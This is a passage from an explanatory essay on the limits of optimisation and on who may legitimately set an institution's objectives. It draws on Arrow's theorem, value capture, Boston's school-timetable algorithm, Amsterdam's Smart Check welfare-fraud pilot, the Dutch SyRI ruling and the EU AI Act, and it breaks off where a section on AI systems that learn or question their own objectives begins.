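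A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951, revised in 1963) that every rule of a certain kind has some such fault. His theorem concerns a finite group of at least two voters and at least three options. Each voter ranks all the options consistently, with ties allowed, and a rule turns these rankings into one consistent ranking for the group, also with ties allowed. No rule can meet all four of these conditions:

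- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

People can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. With an odd number of voters, there is no cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. Parents choosing a start time for one school might have preferences like that, but the possible timetables for 125 schools do not lie along a line.

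Another possible solution is to award points, such as two for a first choice and one for a second. This breaks the third condition, because a voter's opinion of savings can then affect whether sleep beats the present times. It also leaves Rosa, Sam and Tara's three options tied. The group could also count how strongly each person feels, but then someone has to choose a common scale for everyone's feelings.

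Boston avoided the problem by letting officials set the weights, but its survey found no agreement for them to follow. At one school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that as their favourite time, and no other time had general support. Such disagreement is not the same as a cycle in majority preferences, which studies of real votes have found only occasionally. Arrow's theorem therefore shows that people designing an institution cannot count on finding a consistent group preference, not that groups usually lack one.

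### Values with no common scale

A single official may have trouble combining different considerations into one number. Liu and colleagues describe a study of American housing vouchers, which found that the rules for prioritising applicants mix traditional ideas about who deserves help with local ties and health needs. To turn these into one objective, an official would have to decide how many years of living in a town count for as much as a serious illness.

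The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equal. Suppose an official compares a timetable that gives teenagers more sleep with one that gives young children more time with their parents, and judges that neither is better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, so the first timetable plus a saving of $1,000 would be better than the second. But she may still think that neither is better, and if both her judgements are right, the original timetables were not equal.

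Many philosophers conclude that two options cannot be compared if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang disagrees, and uses the creativity of artists as an example. Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless painter whom she calls Talentlessi. She then considers a series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. She argues that a slight improvement in one respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. Chang says that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

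Some critics distrust her chain of small steps because it resembles the old puzzle about removing one grain at a time from a heap of sand. The philosopher John Broome thinks such cases are vague, so there is no definite fact about which option is better. Others think one option is better but people cannot tell which.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to optimisation, because no single set of numbers is correct whether the timetables are on a par, incomparable or vaguely related. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger. If the formula gives both timetables the same number, it gives the first timetable plus $1,000 a larger one and so ranks it above the second, a verdict the official rejected. If it gives them different numbers, it ranks one timetable above the other, which she also rejected. A correct set of numbers exists only if one timetable really is better, and officials would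 still have to find out which.

Many options are easy to compare without a common scale. An official can reject a timetable that gives one school's students five more minutes of sleep but sends hundreds of small children home in the dark, without calculating how much sleep is worth how much safety.

### How measures change the people who use them

An institution that adopts a score may lose some of the aims it began with. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when a person or institution with subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and comes to reason mainly with that version. For example, a person who takes up walking for her health and pleasure may buy a step counter and end up pacing indoors late at night to reach 10,000 steps.

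Nguyen's main institutional example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. The schools once had different missions, such as training local lawyers or serving poor communities. After a magazine began to rank them on one scale, many put money and effort into whatever raised their rank, and applicants came to assume that the best school was the highest-ranked one that would admit them.

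In value capture, unlike the failures that Goodhart's law describes, people lose sight of the goal itself, so they may not notice that the measure no longer tracks it.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores are enjoyable in games but often make work and study worse. Part of his answer is that people can take up a game's goal for an evening, then drop it or play something else. A law school cannot easily drop a ranking that applicants and employers use.

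The evidence for value capture comes mostly from individual cases, and a change of values is not always a loss. A hospital that starts counting infections may come to care more about hygiene, and for good reason. Nguyen's complaint applies when people adopt a measure because it is clear and widely shared, without asking whether it suits them.

Measures can also change the thing they describe. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials make a society "legible" by simplifying it so that they can count, tax and manage it. In his opening example, foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, and ignored its fodder, berries, medicinal plants and wildlife. They then replaced mixed woods with straight rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first crop grew very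 well, partly because of the soil the old forest had left, but later crops did badly, and villagers lost many other things the woods had given them.

Scott does not think legibility always leads to disaster. Governments need it to vaccinate children and to conscript soldiers. In his view, the worst failures also require great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. The last condition did not hold in Boston, where the public resisted within two weeks.

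Boston's plan did not last long enough to show whether its measures would have changed the schools. But the School Committee had decided that all future timetables should optimise the same criteria. One of these counted every high-school start after 8:00 as a success, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later. A district using this target for ten years might have come to regard an 8:05 start as the solution to teenagers' lack of sleep.

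### What a fixed budget hides

Boston officials said they had to start elementary schools earlier to control transport costs, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). With more buses, more schools could have started at a popular time. A program finds a good timetable for the budget it is given, and people who see only the timetable may forget that somebody chose that budget.

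Liu and colleagues similarly argue that organisations often use predictions to ration scarce help when providing more help might serve their goals better. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) work out when providing more help is the better choice. In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off people in a population, such as those who will be out of work the longest. It predicts how each person will fare and screens as many of those with the worst predictions as it has staff for. The system's value is the share of the worst-off people whom it screens.

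The agency can improve the system by predicting better or by screening more people. The model measures the quality of the predictions by *R*², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain, which runs from 0 to 1. It assumes that outcomes and errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Suppose that the population is 1,000, that the agency wants to find the worst-off 200, and that it can screen 200 people. The formula in the paper then gives these results:

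| | *R*² | People screened | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 200 | 87 |
| With better predictions | 0.45 | 200 | 109 |
| With more screening | 0.25 | 400 | 138 |

The agency finds 22 more of the worst-off people with better predictions and 51 more with more screening. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the second gain divided by the first the prediction-access ratio. Here it is more than 2, so the agency should expand screening unless that costs more than twice as much as improving the predictions. The researchers prove that, for small, equal improvements in each, the ratio is at least 1 whenever *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency cannot screen more people than the group contains. Better predictions help most when the existing ones explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly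 perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find.

Researchers tested this on German employment records covering 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015. Its *R*² was 0.15, which is typical of attempts to predict life outcomes. About 15% of the periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. To reach three-quarters of these, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk, and an office could make up the difference by screening more people.

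These results depend on the assumption that screening someone by mistake does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job training, but an office that investigates claimants for overpayments could not use the same calculation. The study also does not address whether the people who will be unemployed longest would benefit most from training. It does show how much an agency can miss by treating its capacity as fixed and trying only to improve its predictions.

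The timing of a decision can also be a hidden limit on optimisation. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) study an agency that can wait for more information before it decides whom to help. Suppose 100 tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction every month, and another 100 each have a 10% chance. After two months, the agency knows more about the tenants who still have homes, but on average these include only 25 of the first group, compared with 81 of the second.

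Shirali and colleagues prove that waiting can make the agency worse at ranking the remaining people by risk, even as it predicts each person's risk more accurately, because the people at highest risk are the easiest to identify and leave first. An agency that compared only the accuracy of its predictions would miss this. Acting early is better when risks are very unequal or when the agency can afford to help many people. Their model assumes that each person's risk stays the same until help arrives, which may not be true in practice.

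### The case for optimising anyway

Supporters of optimisation can reply that it also helps people see their limits. The two studies of prediction are themselves exercises in optimisation. In Boston, Bertsimas and colleagues plotted the number of buses needed for each level of community satisfaction, as measured by a survey. Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district had never before been able to quantify such a trade-off. A school official quoted in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) called the work "really eye opening", because he could now understand how any change would alter costs and equity, and how many students it would affect.

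Trade-offs exist whether or not anyone calculates them. Boston's old timetable already made buses cheaper but left teenagers with less sleep, and nobody had defended that choice for decades. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that districts without a way to plan for the whole city make piecemeal changes that favour the loudest and best-connected schools. When the city dropped the plan, it kept a timetable that its superintendent said contained "institutional inequities".

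Optimisation can also show how timetables perform on several objectives without combining them into a single score. If one timetable does at least as well as another on every objective and better on at least one, officials can discard the worse one without weighting the objectives. In Boston, the designers found that the city could have fewer early starts for teenagers and fewer late finishes for young children at little or no cost, which planners working by hand had missed for years.

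Goodman, the law professor who wrote both essays in The Regulatory Review, adds that an algorithm is easy to adjust. The designers could have run it again with more weight on stability, perhaps only for families with children at several schools, though the result would have been less equal. She thinks parents should have been able to try such changes themselves. The Boston Globe published a simulation that let readers do so, but only after the plan had been abandoned.

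Ito had signed a newspaper article against the plan. He changed his mind after meeting the designers, and came to think that people who understood its purpose would have agreed it was better overall. Goodman is less certain, and accepts that too many families might have rejected it however well officials explained it. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) suggests that the algorithm fuelled the conflict by making the choices stark. That is a drawback, but parents of tired teenagers had a grievance before anyone calculated it, and a timetable that causes little conflict may still be unfair.

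Bertsimas and colleagues go too far when they describe their method as a way to base decisions on "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". Families had agreed on some broad aims, but not on how to weight them or what they would mean for their own school.

### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding standard than finding the best option. He described people who decide what would be acceptable, look at options one at a time, and take the first that passes. They lower their standards if nothing passes and raise them if options pass too easily. Simon later called this satisficing. It doesn't require a common scale. Someone choosing a job, for example, can set one minimum for pay and another for climate without deciding how much pay a better climate is worth. Simon suggested that groups could use it too,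 with a minimum for each member.

San Francisco tried something close to this in 2021, when Delarue and Martin, two of Boston's designers, helped the city change its school times. UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* quotes Delarue as saying that they looked for timetables that were "good enough" and would not ruin the bus budget. They simplified the calculation to take tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add a requirement and see which timetables remained. The city changed the times of all 133 schools and saved nearly $5.5 million a year.

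Most elementary-school families and staff surveyed the following year approved of the change, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Satisfaction differed between groups, averaging 3.41 for Asian families and 2.98 for African American families, according to a student project at Georgia Tech (2023). San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts, and the schools were teaching online when officials planned the change. Comparing the two cities therefore cannot show how much of the success was due to the new method.

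The method answers much of Rittel and Webber's objection. Officials can restate the problem whenever a proposed timetable reveals something they had forgotten, and they can stop when they find one they can accept. Language models may make this easier. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had one model help another, which played a parent or school official, to choose start times for ten schools. The models reached the best timetable in 65% of conversations, compared with 17% when the simulated person had to explain everything at once. But each simulated person's preferences were set by a fixed formula from the start. The experiment shows that conversation can bring out existing preferences, but not whether it helps people who have yet to form them.

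Showing options side by side and setting separate minimums also work fairly well for values that share no common scale. Officials can reject timetables that are worse in every way or fail a minimum, then choose among the rest without pretending that a formula has ranked them. They still have to choose the minimums, which can hide trade-offs as much as a budget does. A rule that no school may finish before 2:00 would have spared Boston's youngest pupils the 1:15 finish, but it might have required more buses or earlier starts for someone else.

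Neither satisficing nor adding more measures does much to prevent measures from changing an institution. Satisficing removes the pressure to keep raising a number, but a district can become as attached to a minimum as to a maximum, and may stop asking about anything it doesn't measure. Adding more measures could make this worse. The best protection is probably for officials to keep listening to people who don't use the measures, as Boston's officials did when parents described what a school day ending at 1:15 would do to their families.

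Exploring the options before voting does not remove voting cycles either. A school-zoning project presented at the University of Michigan lets people learn what they want by reacting to maps, then combines their preferences by standard voting methods, so Arrow's theorem applies at the last step. Rosa, Sam and Tara could spend weeks exploring timetables together and agree that all three are good enough. That might make each of them readier to accept defeat, but if their rankings stay the same, a majority will still prefer another timetable to whichever one they pick. Someone will therefore need the authority to end the discussion.

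## Who may set the objective, and how law tests it

If the head of the bus company chose a school timetable because the committee could not agree on one, parents could object that the decision was not his to make, even if he chose well. Their objection is about legitimacy, the right of a person or body to decide for others, which is separate from whether the goal behind the decision is good.

### A good goal and the right to set it

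Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, borrow three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness concern how an office uses its power, and the worth of an objective concerns what the power is for, but none of these settles who should hold it. For example, being much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively does not entitle you to make decisions about his savings.

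A good aim can also come from people with no right to rule. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, yet Stone and Mittelstadt accept that it was justified in enforcing its law against murder. The reverse happens too, since people with every right to set a goal may set a bad one. A benefit office could face any of four situations:

| | Good goal | Bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Set by someone entitled to set it** | An elected council asks for software to find people who are missing out on benefits | An elected minister asks for software to find people who will abandon a rightful claim |
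| **Set by someone not entitled to set it** | A contractor secretly makes the software ignore debts that cost more to collect than they bring in | A contractor who earns a fee for each flag secretly makes the software flag more people |

Whether a goal is good and whether an official has the right to pursue it are not completely independent questions. A law may grant power only for certain purposes, and an official who uses it for another exceeds her authority. If parliament has told an office to pay people what they are owed, an official who sends out extra forms to stop them claiming has a bad goal and no right to pursue it. But lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so most grants of power leave officials some discretion, and they can use it badly without exceeding their authority.

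### Consistent decisions and decisions with reasons

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses "legitimacy" more broadly, to mean whether automating a decision at all is morally justifiable. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put this question before fairness because, they argue, debating how a fundamentally unjust institution divides benefits and burdens wastes time at best, and at worst helps make the institution respectable.

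They also ask what makes a decision arbitrary, using a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Decision makers may be inconsistent, as when two caseworkers reach different conclusions about identical claims, or they may consistently follow a rule without a good reason for it. A coach who always picks a running team by the colour of people's shoes is arbitrary in the second way.

Software largely removes inconsistency by applying the same rule every time, but it does not supply reasons for the rule. Code that implements an existing policy, or a model trained to imitate caseworkers' past decisions, is only as well reasoned as the policy or those decisions. Strict consistency can also defeat a rule's purpose. In an American system for deciding who should get a carer from the state, an assessor recorded that, because one person was an amputee, they had no foot problems.

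A model that predicts an outcome gives a rule a reason only in relation to the organisation's own goals. It uses a fact about someone only as far as that fact helps to predict something the organisation cares about. This seems better than the coach's reliance on shoe colour, which does not help him win races. But an office that wants claimants to give up, and has a good model of who will, also meets this standard. American law requires government rules to have a rational basis, but if that means only that they help to achieve the government's stated goals, it does not test the goals either. Private companies are often free to decide without any good reason.

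Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that an organisation's goals may themselves be the problem. For example, the health-care system whose software underestimated the needs of black patients may have wanted only to cut costs.

They conclude that in serious matters an organisation must explain how its target relates to "goals that all stakeholders can agree on". Many ordinary policies would fail this test, because people with a stake in welfare or policing often disagree about goals. Stone and Mittelstadt object that the test concerns only what power is for, and so cannot show who is entitled to it. Their objection is mostly fair, though the chapter does touch on entitlement when it warns that programmers who must interpret a vague policy may end up "usurping the authority to define policy".

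### Three possible sources of authority

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three grounds on which someone could have the right to decide for others: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. They expect different grounds to suit different cases, and they assume that people who already legitimately hold a power need no new permission to use it. They focus on new relations of power. COMPAS, for example, gave the company that made it some influence over whom American courts detain.

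The three grounds give different results for a private employer, such as a company whose software rejects job applicants who seem likely to leave within a year, and a public agency, such as a benefit office whose software looks for overpayments.

Consent turns another person's power over you into an extension of your own choice, if you know what you are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. An applicant with other offers who reads a clear notice about the software might really consent to it. One who needs work by the end of the month cannot easily refuse, and if every employer in the trade buys similar software, refusing achieves nothing. Benefit claimants have no alternative, because only the benefit office pays the benefit. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works at best where the stakes are low. They add that poor people are the most likely to face systems to which they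 never validly consented, because they have the fewest alternatives.

They also doubt that most people could understand such systems well enough to give informed consent. Objectives are easier to understand than models. An applicant who can't follow the statistics can still understand that the company rejects people it expects to leave, and can object to that.

John Rawls's idea of public reason resembles Habermas's test of what everyone affected could accept. In Stone and Mittelstadt's summary, power is legitimate only if its holders follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Anyone defending those essentials has to appeal to beliefs that citizens share, such as the equality of basic rights, and not to a particular religion or philosophy of life. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, applies a similar test to algorithms.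 Under that test, an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse.

Public reason can exclude some goals. An employer could not give all its applicants an acceptable reason for screening out members of one religion, and a benefit office could not give claimants an acceptable reason for secretly keeping them from money the law grants them. Public reason helps much less in choosing among the goals that remain. Reasonable people disagree about whether an employer should prefer loyalty to talent, and about how many needless investigations one recovered overpayment is worth. Rawls himself did not require public reasons for most political questions. Stone and Mittelstadt think the idea may still work for systems that have become part of the basic structure of society, and within groups whose members share more of their beliefs, such as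 some professions.

Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation the most promising ground, although it does not guarantee good results. It appeals because it gives citizens equal influence over a decision, so nobody simply rules over anybody else. For the benefit office, parties would tell voters what they plan to do about overpayments, and people could challenge the policy between elections. The employer would not need a vote on its hiring software. Stone and Mittelstadt point to insurers, which set their own premiums within limits that parliaments and regulators lay down. An employer can likewise choose its hiring goals as long as it obeys discrimination law.

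They use the same arrangement to answer the objection that voters lack technical knowledge. Elected bodies set general limits, and experts work out the details. But some details are value judgements, such as the weight that the benefit office's formula gives to a missed overpayment. No elected body has really authorised that weight if only the engineers know it. The office could publish it and ask someone who answers to voters to approve it.

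In real democracies, wealth and education give some citizens far more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so on their view an imperfect vote still confers some legitimacy. A vote can also settle a dispute without revealing a consistent public preference, because under Arrow's theorem there may not be one.

### Authority that people accept

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) follows a sociological tradition going back to Weber and uses "legitimacy" to mean public recognition, the widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. He separates this from how well an AI system works, and even from whether it has the right objectives. A perfectly benevolent AI could still cause a political crisis if people did not accept its authority. His main evidence is social media platforms. They gave far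 more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public came to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

Abiri wants the law to make recognition more likely. He proposes that public bodies people already accept should make the important rules and explain them in locally familiar terms, and that anyone affected by a decision should be able to get an impartial review. He does not think good procedure is enough. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can improve how Meta moderates speech, but it cannot explain why Meta should have that power. The same doubt applies to the rules companies write for their AI models.

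Stone and Mittelstadt object to this use of the word because the public can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They argue that mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because calculation looks objective and people stop questioning what they use every day. But Abiri does not claim that recognition makes power rightful, so the two accounts are compatible. A government needs recognition for its policies to last, and it also needs the right to make them, even when nobody is complaining.

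### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model for which officials had tried to win acceptance by making it fair. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, drawing on an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were passing suspicious benefit applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators, and pick out more of the applications that had errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

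The model used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It sent anyone with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and it also had to choose a definition of fairness. Figures for the first version of the model show how much depended on that choice:

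| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags in the group that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, Dutch citizens fared worse. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. Engineers reweighted the past cases used to train the model, and the gap almost disappeared.

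The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. The model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The comparison with caseworkers is rough because accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center article, caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced them.

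The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, represented the people whom Smart Check would screen. Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and dropped some variables, including age, in response to its comments. But in March 2022, long before the pilot, the members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The city continued the experiment despite their argument that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate".

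Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the whole project ended in autumn 2024.

The performance assessment therefore ended the project, which the Participation Council's objection had not stopped. If the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have kept using Smart Check against the council's wishes. That would not obviously have been wrong. Other residents also have a stake in how the city checks claims, so a committee that speaks for recipients has no clear right to a veto.

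But the officials' own authority was not clear either. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would say that software creates no new need for authorisation when officials use it within a system that is already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reject this view, arguing that the need arises whenever the power itself changes, even if the system was already coercive.

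Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner who informally advised Amsterdam, questioned the objective by asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. The pilot's results could not have settled either point. Amsterdam kept the same objective when it gave up the software, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, fairly points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased.

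### Four questions for a court

When a public body interferes with people's rights, they can often ask a court to examine its aim as well as its methods. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere do this with a proportionality test. Lord Reed, a British judge, set it out as four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. In slightly simpler words, they are:

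1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have done the job without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure's contribution to the aim outweigh its effects on the people whose rights it limits?

Suppose a benefit office wants to read claimants' private messages to look for overpayments. A court would almost certainly accept that recovering overpaid money is a proper aim, and that private messages might reveal some overpayments. The office would probably fail on the third question if comparing wage records would find nearly as many overpayments. If nothing milder worked, the court would still have to weigh the money against the loss of privacy for thousands of people who had received the right amount.

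Performance figures can help answer every question except the first. They can show whether reading messages finds overpayments, whether a milder method finds as many, and how much money the office recovers, but they can't show how much privacy is worth.

### The SyRI judgment

The Hague District Court (2020) applied a test of this kind to SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to link records from different agencies and find people with a higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. Several civil-society groups argued that the law behind it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Under Article 8, an interference must have a basis in law, serve one of a list of aims, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The court left open whether the legal basis was clear enough, and decided the case on the other points:

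| Step | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Nobody disputed that the law had one, the country's economic well-being |
| Importance of the aim | Sufficient, given the scale of fraud, including an estimated €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud |
| Suitable means | SyRI was "not an unsuitable instrument", and the state did not have to prove beforehand that it worked |
| Alternative means | The claimants had not shown that stricter checks on new applications would remove the need for SyRI |
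| Fair balance | The law failed, because it did too little to protect private life |

SyRI failed at the last step mainly because its use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", according to the Hague District Court's public summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The government refused to disclose the risk model because, it said, people would adapt their behaviour to it. Officials did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, although a report could stay on the register for two years. They had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the judges could not check whether it was selecting people because they were poor or had an immigrant background.

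The judges also objected to the amount of data. The law allowed agencies to combine 17 categories, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. The agencies taking part decided for themselves what each project needed, and no independent body reviewed the whole project in advance.

ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) summarises the ruling as finding that the government's interests were not strong enough to justify the breach of privacy. The judges still thought that fighting fraud was a compelling purpose, and they found nothing wrong with a separate section of the law that lets agencies exchange data for it. The court might well have upheld a new law with the same objective but an open model, less data and independent checks. The government announced in April 2020 that it did not plan to appeal.

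The judges wrote that it was not their duty to decide, as they saw fit, how much weight the competing interests should have. They also did not examine how many cases of fraud SyRI had found, although the claimants argued that its projects had produced no results. The judgment therefore provides little evidence about whether looking for fraud in poor districts was a good objective, or whether SyRI was effective at it.

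### How often courts reject an aim

Courts seldom reject an aim outright. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a case about a ban on covering the face in public, the European Court of Human Rights said that it usually deals with the aim quite briefly. It looked harder in that case, and rejected equality between men and women and human dignity as justifications for the ban. But a government that offers several aims needs only one to be accepted, and the court upheld the ban on the ground of preserving the conditions for "living together".

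An aim is also easy to describe in acceptable terms. A minister can present almost any measure against claimants as protecting public money, and judges rarely have proof of a different motive. An exception is *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), in which the US Supreme Court considered a rule that denied food stamps to households containing unrelated people. The record from Congress suggested that the rule's purpose was to keep "hippies" out of the programme. The court applied a test that is usually much easier to pass than proportionality, but it held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate interest. The government argued that the rule would also prevent fraud, but the court found it too badly designed for that.

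Judges have reached opposite verdicts on similar rules because the rules had different aims. In *R. v. Big M Drug Mart* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a law against Sunday trading because its purpose was to make people observe the Christian sabbath. A year later, in *R. v. Edwards Books*, it upheld an Ontario law that closed many shops on Sundays to give shop workers a common day off. Counting the shops that stayed shut would not have revealed this difference in purpose.

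### Purposes in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers can reject purposes more directly than courts do, by listing the ones they forbid. The EU's AI Act contains such a list, but its accuracy rule takes a system's intended purpose as given. The Act defines that purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so the provider writes the description against which others will measure its product. The accuracy rule will apply from December 2027 to high-risk systems, which include software that public bodies use to assess benefit claims.

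Article 5 of the Act forbids certain uses of AI, even if the provider can show that its system performs them without error. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things, software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A benefit office would probably break this rule if it investigated families because of their social media posts about holidays. It would be less likely to break it if it scored claims using income records that claimants had supplied for that purpose. Whether the Act bans a particular fraud score can therefore depend on what counts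 as disproportionate, which a court would again decide by weighing burdens against benefits.

The newest ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake naked ones. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A nudification app that performs better can do more harm, because a more realistic picture can humiliate its victim more. To ban these apps, lawmakers needed a view about what people may do to one another and the authority to impose it, not test results.

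A list of bans does not cover most objectives. A benefit office may lawfully look for overpayments or for underpayments, and the Act provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Lawful, popular and unjust

An objective can be unjust even if a majority supports it, parliament approves it and the courts accept it. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority spent years making many parents repay their entire childcare allowance if they could not prove that they had paid a small part of the costs themselves. Politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and criticised lawmakers and judges as well as officials. The government resigned the following month.

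Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, argue that a decision can reflect the citizens' will and still be illegitimate if it is ill-conceived and harmful enough. They draw on the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who doubts that what people want can always justify a decision, since people are often unreasonable.

One alternative is to give authority to whoever knows best. This works on a wildlife tour, where the guide knows when it is dangerous to stay and take more photographs. In politics, though, there is seldom enough evidence to show which decision is best. Peter proposes that people follow what is right where they can establish it, and otherwise settle their conflicting claims democratically. Rubel and colleagues broadly agree, but they doubt that a vote can always settle such claims, because on a subject such as abortion it may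 produce only a truce.

Stone and Mittelstadt's distinction allows a different description of the Dutch case, in which parliament had the right to set the policy but set a bad one. The policy was wrong on either description, so the disagreement is partly about the word "legitimate". But the disagreement could matter to an official who has to carry out such a policy. She has no duty to obey if the goal is bad enough to remove the government's authority. Otherwise, she has to weigh a duty to obey against the harm to the families.

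Anyone who condemns a lawful and popular goal needs reasons that do not depend on the law or on opinion polls. People had such reasons for objecting to nudification apps before the EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026, because making a fake naked picture of a colleague was already wrong.

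## Systems that learn or question their own objectives

Voters, ministers and judges can all approve a bad objective, so some AI researchers have tried to address the problem by designing the systems differently. One proposal is to have a system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. Another is to build a system that can judge whether its goal is worth pursuing and object if it isn't.

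### Russell's case against fixed objectives

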